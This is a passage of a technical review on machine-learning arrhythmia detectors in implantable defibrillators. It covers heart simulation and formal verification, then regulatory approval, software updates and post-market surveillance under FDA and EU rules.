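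Blood flow is less useful for deciding whether to treat VT. Delasnerie, Biendel and colleagues (2023), in *Hemodynamical consequences and tolerance of sustained ventricular tachycardia*, measured arterial pressure during 114 VTs in 58 patients. Patients tolerated 53 of the VTs but not the other 61, which doctors had to stop immediately. A device that withheld treatment whenever it found a good pulse would leave many tolerated VTs untreated, and some could later turn into VF. The device would have to keep checking the pulse throughout the episode and treat as soon as flow fell.

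The check that Keene and colleagues designed can prevent inappropriate shocks but cannot find VF that the ordinary rules miss, because its sensor switches on only after those rules suspect VF. A device could instead measure blood flow every few seconds and investigate whenever the pulse disappeared, even if the measured heart rate was low. That would use more battery power, and a loose sensor or sudden movement might trigger false alarms.

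## Testing against simulated hearts and formal proof

A simulated heart can show how a heart would have responded to a different decision by the device, which recorded electrograms can't. In closed-loop testing, a heart model produces an electrogram, the device's algorithm analyses it, and any pacing or shock changes the model's state and therefore the electrogram it produces next. Some researchers have also tried to prove that a device behaves correctly in every situation a heart model allows.

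### Simple and detailed heart models

The simplest models only calculate when each part of the heart activates. A node represents a place such as the atrioventricular node, and a path between two nodes delays the impulse by a set number of milliseconds. Each node or path is a timed automaton, which has a set of states and clocks that determine when it moves between them. For example, a node that has just activated can't activate again until its recovery clock runs out.

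A hybrid automaton combines discrete states with quantities that change continuously, such as voltage. In *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing*, Yip, Andalam and colleagues (2016) modelled the heart as a sparse network of cells, each a hybrid automaton. A typical heart cell rests at about −85 mV, activates if its neighbours push it above about −40 mV, and peaks at about +45 mV.

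Tissue simulations divide the muscle into a fine mesh and calculate the voltage *V* at every point. A common equation is

C × ∂V/∂t = (1/β) × ∇·(σ∇V) − I_ion + I_stim.

Here *C* is the capacitance of the cell membrane, β the membrane area per unit of volume and σ the conductivity of the tissue. The three terms on the right are the current from neighbouring tissue, the current through the cell's membrane and the current from the device's pulses.

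A model also has to convert this activity into the signal that an electrode would record. Ai, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *An intracardiac electrogram model to bridge virtual hearts and implantable cardiac devices*, treat each moving wave of activation as a pair of opposite charges, which contributes

V = K × cos φ / r².

*K* is the strength of the pair, *r* its distance from the electrode and φ the angle between its direction and the line to the electrode. A wave four times as far away contributes one sixteenth as much. The model adds up the signals from all waves, including those in other chambers, so it can reproduce oversensing. In one test, a simulated pacemaker counted a slow atrial wave twice. Ai and colleagues consider the signals good enough for testing pacemakers, which rely mainly on timing, but not yet for ICDs, which also compare beat shapes. A neural network that analyses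 the whole waveform probably needs even more realistic signals.

Abbas, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *High-Level Modeling for Computer-Aided Clinical Trials of Medical Devices*, simplified the simulation by pasting beat shapes from patients' recordings onto the output of a timing model. They also tried a model that does not simulate the heart. It learns short pieces of waveform from recordings and the probability that each piece follows another, then strings the pieces together into new electrograms.

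| Model | What it calculates | Link to patient data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When each part activates | Published ranges for each delay, recorded beat shapes | Nobody knows how its 30 or more delays vary together |
| Hybrid cells | Voltage in a sparse network | Comparison with detailed cell models | Simplified anatomy and signals |
| Tissue | Current through the muscle | Heart shape from scans, published conduction speeds | Slow to compute and laborious to prepare |
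| Learned signal | The electrogram alone | Fitted directly to recordings | Cannot respond to treatment |

If researchers draw each delay separately from its published range, some of the simulated hearts may combine values that no patient has. A model learned from recordings avoids this problem, but it will never produce a rhythm outside what it learned from them.

### SimICD

*SimICD* (Lydon, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) connects a tissue model of the ventricles to a virtual ICD with rules based on Boston Scientific's manuals. The program saves copies of the heart's state as it runs. When the virtual ICD triggers pacing, the program restarts the simulated heart from the copy saved at the right moment and adds the pulses. The ICD then checks the rhythm again and moves to its next treatment if the VT continues.

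The four virtual patients share the same basic heart, derived from CT scans. One is healthy, one can have bursts of VT from a small spot of muscle, and two also have a scar, in the left or right ventricle. Each scar is an ellipse of dead tissue with a slowly conducting strip through the middle, so an impulse can keep circling in a figure of eight.

In the first test, a patient had bursts of 8 to 10 beats at 120 to 150 beats per minute. The bursts ended before the ICD's timer ran out, so the device correctly withheld treatment. In both patients with scars, a single train of standard pacing pulses ended a slower VT, but a faster VT continued after both trains the device was allowed to deliver.

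Lydon and colleagues then lengthened the interval between pacing pulses from the standard 81% of the VT's interval to 88%. For a VT with beats 340 ms apart, this meant a pulse every 299 ms instead of every 275 ms. At the longer interval, eight pulses ended the fast VT in one patient, and the other patient needed twelve.

The results agree, but only qualitatively, with clinical findings that standard pacing works less well against fast VT. The researchers also adjusted the settings until they worked in two hearts with idealised scars, so the study doesn't show that 88% is better for real patients. It doesn't examine missed VF or inappropriate shocks for SVT either, because the model has no atria, and therefore no SVT, and the published tests include neither VF nor a shock. This kind of test could still be useful for a learned detector, which has to classify the signal after a failed burst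 of pacing, when that signal may not have been in its training recordings.

Four patients is also far too few to represent the variety among people with ICDs. Larger groups may be easier to build in studies that follow *SimICD*. According to *An Automated Computational Pipeline for Generating Large-Scale Cohorts of Patient-Specific Ventricular Models* (2025), the main obstacle is the manual work of preparing each heart model, including its muscle fibre directions and scar locations. The pipeline automates this work, and its designers applied it to a large set of hearts from the UK Biobank and other databases.

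### Repeating a clinical trial in simulation

The best test of a simulation is whether it predicts what happens in patients. Several groups have used RIGHT for this, a trial of about 2,000 people that compared the discriminators in ICDs from Medtronic and Guidant, which Boston Scientific later bought. The investigators had assumed that Guidant's discriminator, Rhythm ID, would carry a 25% lower risk of inappropriate treatment, but the risk was 34% higher.

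Abbas and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether a simulation could have warned them. They created 600 versions of their timing model for each of 19 heart conditions and ran both algorithms on the resulting episodes, more than 11,000 in all. They used an open loop, in which treatment had no effect on the heart, because they were testing only whether the device classified the rhythm correctly. Rhythm ID did worse, and *In-silico pre-clinical trials for implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (2016) reports that it still did when they changed the mix of arrhythmias.

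*Computer Aided Clinical Trials for Implantable Cardiac Devices* (Mangharam, 2018) describes a later version that took its heart rates from earlier clinical studies. The table shows the rates of inappropriate treatment.

| Test | Rhythm ID | Medtronic |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 simulation, equal mix of conditions | 6.65% | 2.91% |
| Later simulation, without the added heart-rate data | 9.99% | 3.88% |
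| 2018 simulation, with the heart-rate data | 33.22% | 15.62% |
| 2018 simulation, also with RIGHT's mix of rhythms | 45.6% | 23.11% |
| RIGHT itself | 62.2% | 45.9% |

Medtronic did better in all the simulations, as it did in the trial, but the rate for Rhythm ID varied almost sevenfold with the assumptions. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because RIGHT's figures are shares of the treatments that devices delivered, while the simulated figures are shares of all simulated episodes.

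Mangharam also estimated how soon patients would receive their first inappropriate treatment and found a 30% higher risk with Rhythm ID, close to the trial's 34%. This match is hard to interpret, because a device that errs in 33% of episodes instead of 16% should roughly double the risk if patients have episodes equally often.

Jang, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Evaluation of Computer-aided Clinical Trials for Medical Devices*, came closer still, with a final difference of 9.8 percentage points against the 10.1 they give for RIGHT. But they had combined the simulation with data generated from RIGHT's own results, so the 9.8 figure wasn't a prediction. More usefully, they also measured how far the assumed mix of arrhythmias would have to change before the conclusion reversed. The required change was 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the direction of the result didn't depend much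 on the mix.

In *Model-based Pre-clinical Trials for Medical Devices Using Statistical Model Checking*, Yang, Gu and Jiang (2021) closed the loop by letting the virtual ICD's treatment act on the heart model. Treatment resets the model, so it always works. Each virtual patient has 68 randomly drawn parameters and receives both devices, which would be impossible in a real trial. The program keeps adding simulations until the results support one of two hypotheses with 95% confidence. It stopped after 582 simulations, each covering about 17 minutes, with the result that Rhythm ID was more likely to give inappropriate treatment. Two tests with other outcome measures also stopped after exactly 582 rounds, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why.

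The agreement with RIGHT looks weaker given the type of device simulated. Zanker and colleagues note that Rhythm ID's extra risk was significant in devices with one lead but not in those with two. Yang and colleagues simulated only the two-lead version, and the Pennsylvania timing model also represents a device with an atrial lead. The simulations therefore reproduced the trial's overall result in the type of device for which the trial found no clear difference.

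All these groups also knew the result before they started. In another paper from Pennsylvania, also titled *Computer Aided Clinical Trials for Implantable Cardiac Devices*, Abbas, Jiang and colleagues (2016) claim that a simulation could have predicted RIGHT's failure. Publishing a prediction before a trial ends would be a much stronger test. The researchers also reconstructed both algorithms from published descriptions, which may differ from the software in the devices. Jang and colleagues removed that problem by building an interface that feeds simulated signals into a physical ICD.

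Simulation can still be useful even if it doesn't predict exact rates. Abbas and colleagues lengthened the detection time on the same virtual patients and found fewer false detections, in line with the MADIT-RIT trial. A company could compare two versions of a learned detector in the same way, provided it hadn't trained either version on signals from the same heart model. Otherwise a detector might do well by recognising the model's artificial beats.

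### Checking every possible sequence

A simulation tests some sequences of events, and a rare fatal one may not be among them. A model checker covers every sequence that the model allows, and either proves that a property always holds or produces a sequence that breaks it. One useful property is that the device treats sustained VF within 20 seconds:

□(VF → ◇≤20 s (shock or VF over)).

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some point within the stated time".

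A simplified version of Boston Scientific's VF counter classifies each of the latest ten intervals as short or long, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible windows. If the heart model allows any number of missed waves, the checker soon finds a failure in which the counter fills, five long intervals reset the timer, and the cycle repeats forever while the patient is in VF.

The property does hold if the device measures at most two of any ten VF intervals as long and no interval exceeds 700 ms. Short intervals last less than 300 ms, so the counter fills within 8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.8 seconds. The timer then runs for 1 second without resetting. The device moves on only when the latest interval is short, which can take up to 1.7 seconds more, and charging takes 9 seconds. The shock is therefore ready after at most 15.5 seconds, ignoring the final check of the rhythm.

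Real devices are much harder to check because they store the length of each interval. Ten intervals of up to 2 seconds, stored to the nearest millisecond, can combine in about 10³³ ways. This problem, which engineers call state explosion, is why Yang and colleagues used statistical model checking, which runs random simulations and gives a level of confidence instead of a proof.

Simple heart models reduce the number of states, but Yip and colleagues point out that they may allow behaviour that a real heart can't produce. A proof is still valid, because a property that holds for all the behaviour in the model also holds for the real behaviour it includes. However, engineers have to recheck any failure on a more detailed model, because the sequence that caused it may be impossible in a real heart.

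### The 2015 proof about hearts and ICDs

Voltage varies continuously, so a model that includes it has infinitely many states, and a checker can't check each one. In *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, Abbas, Jang and colleagues (2015) proved that the states of one such model can be sorted into a finite number of groups, which is enough for checking it. The model combines a flat grid of heart cells with an ICD's moving sensing threshold and several discriminators, including one that compares beat shapes.

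Two states can share a group if they satisfy the same basic conditions, such as "the device has decided to treat", and can move to the same groups next. A checker can then explore the groups instead of every state and reach the same conclusions. The proof shows that the model always makes at least a minimum amount of progress in one direction, so it can't return to the same region infinitely often. In principle, a checker could therefore test the model for delayed, missed and inappropriate treatment.

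Abbas and colleagues call their results theoretical because they show that the groups exist but give no practical way to find them. The exact calculation involves formulas with exponentials, and mathematicians don't know whether a computer can always decide if such formulas are true. They also prove that approximate calculations give a finite model, but that model can contain false failures that engineers would have to rule out. They didn't check any property of an actual device.

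The proof also assumes that the ICD always decides between VT and SVT within a fixed time, around 30 seconds, after which the run ends. It therefore doesn't cover what a shock does to the heart, or devices that never reach a decision, like the one in Thøgersen's study that never counted enough fast beats to treat.

### Proofs about a neural network

All the simulations and proofs described so far used hand-written detection rules. A neural network has no readable rules to check, so proofs about networks usually concern small changes to a single input. Let *f*_D and *f*_H be a network's scores for "dangerous" and "harmless", and let *x* be a window that it classifies as dangerous. The network is robust at *x* if

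f_D(x + δ) − f_H(x + δ) > 0 for every δ whose values all lie between −ε and ε.

In other words, altering each sample by up to ε cannot change the classification. Testing a million random alterations wouldn't prove this, because the tests might miss one that changes the classification.

Suppose a tiny network receives two samples, x₁ = 2.0 mV and x₂ = 0.5 mV, and has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1.5,

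h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) = 0.5.

The difference between the scores is h₁ − h₂ = 1.0, so the network classifies the signal as dangerous. If each sample can change by up to 0.1 mV, h₁ must lie between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The difference is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so no change of this size can alter the classification.

| Largest change to each sample (ε) | Lower limit from ranges | True smallest difference |
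|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 mV | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 mV | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 mV | −1.0 | 0 |

At 0.3 mV, the method fails even though the network is still robust, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single signal produces both. An exact method checks each combination of on and off units separately. With *k* units there are up to 2^k combinations, so the 141 hidden units of the TinyML winner could in theory produce about 10⁴² if they all work this way. Small changes don't switch most units on or off, so the real number is far lower and proofs for such small networks are much more realistic.

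But such a proof covers very little of what goes wrong in an implant. If a beat's spike rises by 5 mV in 20 ms, neighbouring samples on the spike differ by 1 mV at 250 samples per second. If the same beat arrives one sample later, some values change by 1 mV, which is ten times the limit in the first row, so the proof doesn't cover the shifted beat.

A broken lead can add spikes of several millivolts. Raising ε to cover them wouldn't help, because the permitted changes could then turn low-amplitude VF into a flat line or a normal beat, and no useful network should classify all of those signals as VF.

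The proof also doesn't establish that the original classification was right. If a network misclassifies a patient's VF as SVT, a robustness proof only guarantees the same error on nearly identical signals. The proof doesn't cover a rhythm that differs from every tested recording by more than ε.

Designers can make a proof more useful by choosing changes that happen in patients. For example, they could multiply the whole window by a factor *a* between 1/3 and 1 to represent shrinking VF waves. The unit in the earlier example, with a weighted sum of 6 and a bias of −4, would then compute 6*a* − 4, which is positive only if *a* is above 2/3. Checking this range would reveal the weakness before implantation. A lead fracture is much harder to describe with a formula because the noise it produces varies in size, timing and shape.

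### Proving the rules around the network

It may be easier to prove that a device is safe whatever its network does. The checker can treat the network as a box that may output "dangerous", "harmless" or nothing at any moment. The proof then doesn't depend on how many weights the network has or what their values are.

The simplified counter can break the 20-second limit if the network is allowed to veto treatment for up to eight seconds and the device starts charging only after the veto ends. The shock may then not be ready until 15.5 + 8 = 23.5 seconds after the VF began. A checker would find this sequence even if the network had never behaved that way in a test. If the device charges during the veto, the shock is still ready within 15.5 seconds.

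Such a proof remains valid when the company retrains the network or a memory fault corrupts its weights, as long as the timer and the other rules still work. Run-time enforcers rely on the same idea. The proof can't show that the network prevents any inappropriate shocks, which only testing on patients' rhythms can do. The proof also holds only if the device measures at least eight of every ten VF intervals as short, which depends on the electrode and the patient's VF.

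## Approval, software updates and surveillance

To sell an ICD with a learned detector, a company has to persuade a regulator that the detector is safe enough. Neither US nor European law limits how many VF episodes the detector may miss, so the company proposes a limit and defends it. After approval, the company has to find out whether the detector still meets that limit in patients, which is harder because the worst errors may go unrecorded.

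### Premarket approval in the United States

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and ICDs are in class III, the highest. A class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the company to provide scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

Abbott took an easier route with its cloud filters for implanted monitors. The monitor is a class II device, so Abbott only had to show that the new system was substantially equivalent to the one it already sold. In the clearance record that Innolitics reproduces, Abbott argued that the networks raised no different safety questions because the implant was unchanged. It tested the networks on stored recordings, and FDA cleared them five months after the date on Abbott's summary. A company could hardly make this argument for a network that can trigger or block a shock.

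An established ICD manufacturer would probably apply for a supplement to an existing approval instead of a new approval. FDA's *TPLC* database lists 91 to 111 premarket approvals a year for ICDs from 2021 to 2025, and nearly all of these must be supplements because only a few companies make ICDs.

The Jewel's approval order shows what conditions a learned detector may face. FDA requires a supplement or another type of notice before any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The company must also send annual reports that include the number of devices sold and the causes of any failures in returned devices. FDA can withdraw its approval if the company does not carry out the study the agency ordered.

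### FDA's draft guidance on AI

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the closest thing to a set of rules for such a detector, but it is still a draft. For fiscal 2026, FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA had made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The final version will contain only recommendations, but a company that doesn't follow them will have to justify its own approach.

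Several recommendations address weaknesses in the studies of learned detectors described earlier. Test recordings should be independent of the training data, for example by coming from different hospitals, and developers should have no access to them. The company should explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it releases. Otherwise, developers could adjust a network after seeing the test results and still report those results as if they applied to the adjusted version.

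FDA also recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital, recording equipment and device settings. For an ICD, recording equipment would include the lead, the generator and the position of the electrodes. But a company needs enough patients in a group for statistical proof only if it makes a specific claim about that group. If only 30 people in the test have a particular lead, the detector could recognise all their VF and still have a true miss rate of almost 10% with that lead.

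The company should also test how well the detector performs under foreseeable changes in its input. FDA notes that users are less likely to notice a decline in performance when a device is highly automated, as an ICD is. For a device that needs premarket approval, FDA may therefore require a plan for monitoring performance after the device goes on sale.

The FDA sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The company chooses its success criteria before the study and justifies them clinically. This flexibility makes sense, because a network that can only delay a shock for eight seconds needs less evidence than one that alone determines whether to deliver a shock. But two companies could choose different minimums for similar devices.

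### What the technical standards ask for

ISO 14708-6 is the international standard for implants that treat fast heart rhythms. Its published scope describes tests on sample devices and does not mention a required VF detection rate. The committee wrote the standard for devices with leads in or on the heart and left manufacturers to adapt the tests for newer designs.

The corresponding standard for external defibrillators, IEC 60601-2-4, does set numerical limits. It requires the devices' software to recognise more than 90% of VF and to withhold a shock in more than 95% of rhythms that don't need one. Like the AHA goals, these limits are far too loose for an ICD.

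ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices. The company lists possible hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks and checks what remains. Suppose patients have 0.05 dangerous episodes a year, the detector misses 0.1% of them, and half of the missed episodes are fatal (an invented share). The expected number of deaths per patient-year is

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000025,

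or 2.5 a year among 100,000 patients. ISO 14971 gives no maximum for this figure. The company decides in advance what risk is acceptable and has to defend its choice to the regulator.

IEC 62304 covers how companies develop and maintain medical software. Software that could contribute to a death normally belongs in the standard's strictest class, C, which requires detailed design documents and tests of individual units. Companies classify software as if it were certain to fail, because there is no agreed method for calculating the probability of a programming error.

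The IEC 62304 approach is better at catching ordinary programming errors than a network's mistakes. If a rule requires eight of ten intervals to be short, an engineer can check that the code applies it correctly. A network can perform every multiplication correctly and still misclassify ventricular fibrillation, and the error can't be traced to a single weight the way a bug can be traced to a line of code. IEC 62304 can help ensure that the device runs the intended network, but only tests on patients' rhythms can show whether that network is good enough.

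For risks specific to machine learning, FDA recommends AAMI CR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to AI. It covers problems such as biased data and excessive trust in a model's output. Under both documents, the company decides what error rate is acceptable.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places ICDs in class III because they are powered implants. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to certify devices, examines the technical file and audits the company's quality system. For a new class III implant, it usually also sends its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of experts. The company must get the notified body's approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance.

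The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI that it classifies as high-risk, which generally includes AI used as a safety component of a product that needs outside certification. These duties cover risk management, training data, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The company must state the system's accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum.

The European Parliament has postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems likely to have a negative impact, which should still include a detector that can miss VF. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2028 date in the final text.

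The relationship between the two sets of rules may change again. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. So a company designing an ICD now can't be sure which AI duties will apply when the device reaches the market.

Human oversight is the hardest of these duties to apply to an ICD, because no doctor can review a shock before the device delivers it. The Act lets the form of oversight depend on the system's autonomy and context, so a company could argue that doctors oversee the device by choosing settings, reviewing recordings and switching the network off if it makes repeated errors. Regulators have not yet publicly shown whether they would accept that argument.

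### Approving changes in advance

A company may want to retrain its network every year or two as it collects more recordings. In the United States, each new set of weights would normally need a supplement to the device's premarket approval, because it could change which rhythms the device treats. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get approval for a series of changes in advance. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, for both devices with premarket approval and lower-risk ones.

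FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and deliver the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and unlike the broader AI guidance, it is final (FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025)).

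The planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The company should state how often it will make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same version. If a change is outside the plan or fails its tests, the company needs a new submission.

It is unclear how much freedom FDA would allow for an ICD. FDA particularly encourages companies to discuss their plans early if the device is implanted or keeps people alive. None of the six worked examples in the 2024 guidance is an implant, and the closest is probably software for ventilator settings. A plan to retrain the same network with more SVT recordings seems plausible, but a plan to move it to a new electrode position would be much harder to justify because the signals could be very different.

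### One update from start to finish

Suppose a company has 100,000 patients whose ICDs use a learned detector. From their recordings, the company learns that the network often mistakes SVT for VT in people who develop a conduction block at high heart rates. It adds examples to the training data and retrains the network without changing its layers or inputs. The results below are invented.

The company tests the old and new weights on the same 3,000 dangerous episodes, each from a different patient and none used in training. It should count the episodes that only the new version misses, because comparing total misses could hide a problem. If each version misses four episodes, for example, the new one may be missing four that the old one detected.

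Suppose that, in a test on 3,000 dangerous episodes, the updated version misses one that the old version detected. The upper confidence limit for the rate of new misses is then 4.7 / 3,000, or about 0.16%. At 5,000 dangerous episodes a year, the best estimate is about two new misses a year, but there could be as many as eight. Episodes that only the new version detects may offset some of these. Suppose also that the update cuts the number of patients who receive inappropriate treatment each year from 1,500 to 1,200.

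Sparing 300 people inappropriate treatment may not justify two additional missed arrhythmias, let alone eight. No standard settles this trade-off, so the company should set its limits before it sees the results. It should also keep renewing the test set, because developers who use the same 3,000 episodes for every update will gradually tune the network to those episodes.

The company then has to test the version that will run in the implant, with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Engineers can run a set of windows on the implant's processor and check that every output matches the expected value. They also measure computing time and battery use, and inject memory faults.

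If an authorised plan covers the retraining and the network passes every test in that plan, the company can release the update without another FDA submission, but it still has to document the change. Without such a plan, the company has to apply for a supplement. In Europe, it would ask its notified body to approve the change.

At 8 bits each, the weights of a network as small as the TinyML winner's take up less than 3 kB, so they are easy to send to an implant. The implant must check that they come from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered them. A checksum can reveal accidental damage, but it can't rule out tampering, because an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new checksum.

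A digital signature solves this problem. The company calculates a short code from the update file and signs it with a secret key. The implant checks the signature with a public key, which can't be used to create new signatures, so an attacker who extracts the key from one implant can't forge an update for others. The signed file should also name the device model, electrode arrangement and software version, so that authentic weights can't end up in the wrong kind of device.

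During an update, the implant should write the new weights to spare memory while the old network keeps running. It should then check the update's signature, run a few stored test windows and switch to the new version only if every output is right. It shouldn't switch during a fast rhythm or when the battery is low. The safest place to install a first release is a clinic with an external defibrillator ready.

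Installing a software update carries risks. In 2017 Abbott released a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, which patients had to receive in a clinic. In its safety notice, FDA used earlier updates to estimate a 0.161% chance that the update would be incomplete and the device would return to its old software, and a 0.003% chance that the device would lose all function. If ICDs lost all function at the same rate, updating 100,000 of them would disable about three. Replacing only a table of weights should be safer than replacing the device's main software, but a small gain in accuracy may still not be worth the risk.

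The company could release the software update to 1,000 patients first and wait three months. This might reveal crashes or unexpected battery drain, but the group would have only about 12 dangerous episodes in that time, too few to tell whether the miss rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%.

After an update, the implant can keep the old weights and return to them if the new ones fail a check. Doctors could also order a rollback after an inappropriate shock. A rollback also restores the old version's faults. If the company withdrew that version for safety reasons, the implant should not reinstall it, but could switch off the network and use its ordinary detection rules. The log must record which version was active at each moment, or investigators won't know which network made a fatal error.

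Even a careful company can release a faulty update, as Boston Scientific did with its first software remedy for the pacemaker batteries.

### A network that keeps learning in the patient

The company in this example can test one set of weights because every patient receives the same one. If each implant keeps changing its own weights, 100,000 patients will soon have 100,000 different networks. A test on 3,000 episodes before implantation evaluates the starting weights, and its results may be of little use in predicting how a particular patient's network will perform five years later.

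FDA's guidance on change control plans covers automatic changes, which it also calls continuous learning, and doesn't rule them out. The company would still have to describe the changes in advance and show how each one meets fixed criteria.

An ICD would also have trouble getting correct labels to learn from. If it learns from its own output, it may treat a misclassified SVT as another example of VT and reinforce the mistake. If it learns from the existing rules, it may copy their errors. A doctor can label recordings later, but only those the device has stored.

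The training data would also contain very little VF. With one dangerous episode per 20 patient-years, most patients would provide years of harmless rhythms and no dangerous ones. A network that keeps adjusting to these signals can get better at recognising the patient's normal rhythm while gradually losing its ability to detect VF. The patient and doctor would notice fewer false alarms and might conclude that the network was improving.

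The networks that Jia, Wang and colleagues adjusted to each patient avoid some of these problems because the adjustment happens only once. But the company still can't test each network on much VF from that patient.

A safer form of continued learning would take place on a server. The server could adapt the network to one patient and test it on thousands of other people's VF episodes, and staff could review the result before the new weights were signed. The test could catch a network that no longer detected common forms of VF, though it couldn't guarantee that the network would detect the patient's next episode. Between updates, the implant would run a fixed version that engineers could reproduce and, if necessary, withdraw.

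The company can also test the learning procedure as a whole by replaying years of recordings from many patients. It would let a separate network learn from each patient's history, then test that network on the patient's later dangerous episodes. The number of patients would determine the strength of this test. Few collections contain such long histories, and current ICDs save only short stretches of signal.

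### Surveillance after approval

Remote monitoring is the quickest way to find a rise in false detections. The implant sends recordings of treated episodes, along with lead and battery measurements, to the manufacturer's server. Doctors can then judge whether each treatment was appropriate.

This works well for a large group of patients. If 1,500 of 100,000 patients receive inappropriate treatment each year, about 125 do so each month. An update that cuts this by a fifth would bring the monthly count to 100. The count normally varies by about 11 in either direction, so a few months of data should be enough to reveal the drop, or a similar rise.

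Adverse-event reports cover more kinds of harm but are less systematic. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns its device may have caused a death or serious injury must report it within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. In the EU, manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 to report a death. They must also update their safety report on a class III device at least once a year.

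The US totals are hard to interpret. Reports about ICDs in the FDA's database rose from 19,652 in 2021 to 28,700 in 2023, then fell to 24,629 in 2025. This could reflect changes in the number of patients, the devices or reporting habits. About 62% of the reports since 2021 describe no symptoms or other effects on the patient. Another 18,866 identify no problem with the device or its use, so a missed arrhythmia may be hard to find among them.

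Manufacturers also publish performance reports, which estimate the share of generators and leads still working after each year. These help identify weak batteries and leads that break early. But they mainly count malfunctions, and an ICD can miss VF while every part works as designed. In the case that Lee, Salazar and Tseng described, Boston Scientific concluded that the generator had worked as designed. A learned detector could similarly misclassify VF with no fault in its hardware or code, and the device would still count as working.

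### Arrhythmias that leave no record

All these methods are much better at finding unnecessary treatment than missed arrhythmias, because a device that never detects VF may store nothing.

Let *m* be the true share of dangerous episodes that the device misses, and *r* the share of those misses that leave a recording. If the company counts only recorded episodes, the miss rate appears to be

m × r / (1 − m + m × r).

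The table uses invented figures to show how an update could make the detector worse while the monitoring data improve.

| | Before update | After update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous episodes | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Missed | 50 | 100 |
| Missed but recorded | 10 | 5 |
| True miss rate | 1% | 2% |
| Apparent miss rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |

This could happen if the old version often detected VF too late but still recorded it, while the new one classifies the same VF as harmless from the start and leaves no recording. An automatic system that selected updates by their apparent miss rate would then keep the more dangerous version.

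Better logs would help surveillance if someone reviewed them. The device could record the outputs of the network and the ordinary rules whenever they disagree, which would reveal some errors that led to no treatment. It could also keep the last ten minutes of electrogram in a loop, which takes 150 kB at 250 samples per second and one byte per sample. The device would have to save the loop before new signals overwrote it, for example when the heart stopped responding to pacing for several minutes.

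As in shadow operation, doctors need to read the implants of patients who die, even when the death seems to have another cause. The manufacturer could find these patients through death registers.

Reading even a sample of devices after death would be useful. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 patients die each year, and investigators read the devices of 500 of them, chosen at random. If they find no missed arrhythmias, and the devices keep enough signal to reveal any, the upper limit on the share of deaths that follow a missed arrhythmia is 3 / 500, or 0.6%. That would still allow for 30 such deaths a year, but remote monitoring alone can't set any reliable limit. The sample must be random because families and doctors are more likely to return a device when they suspect it failed.
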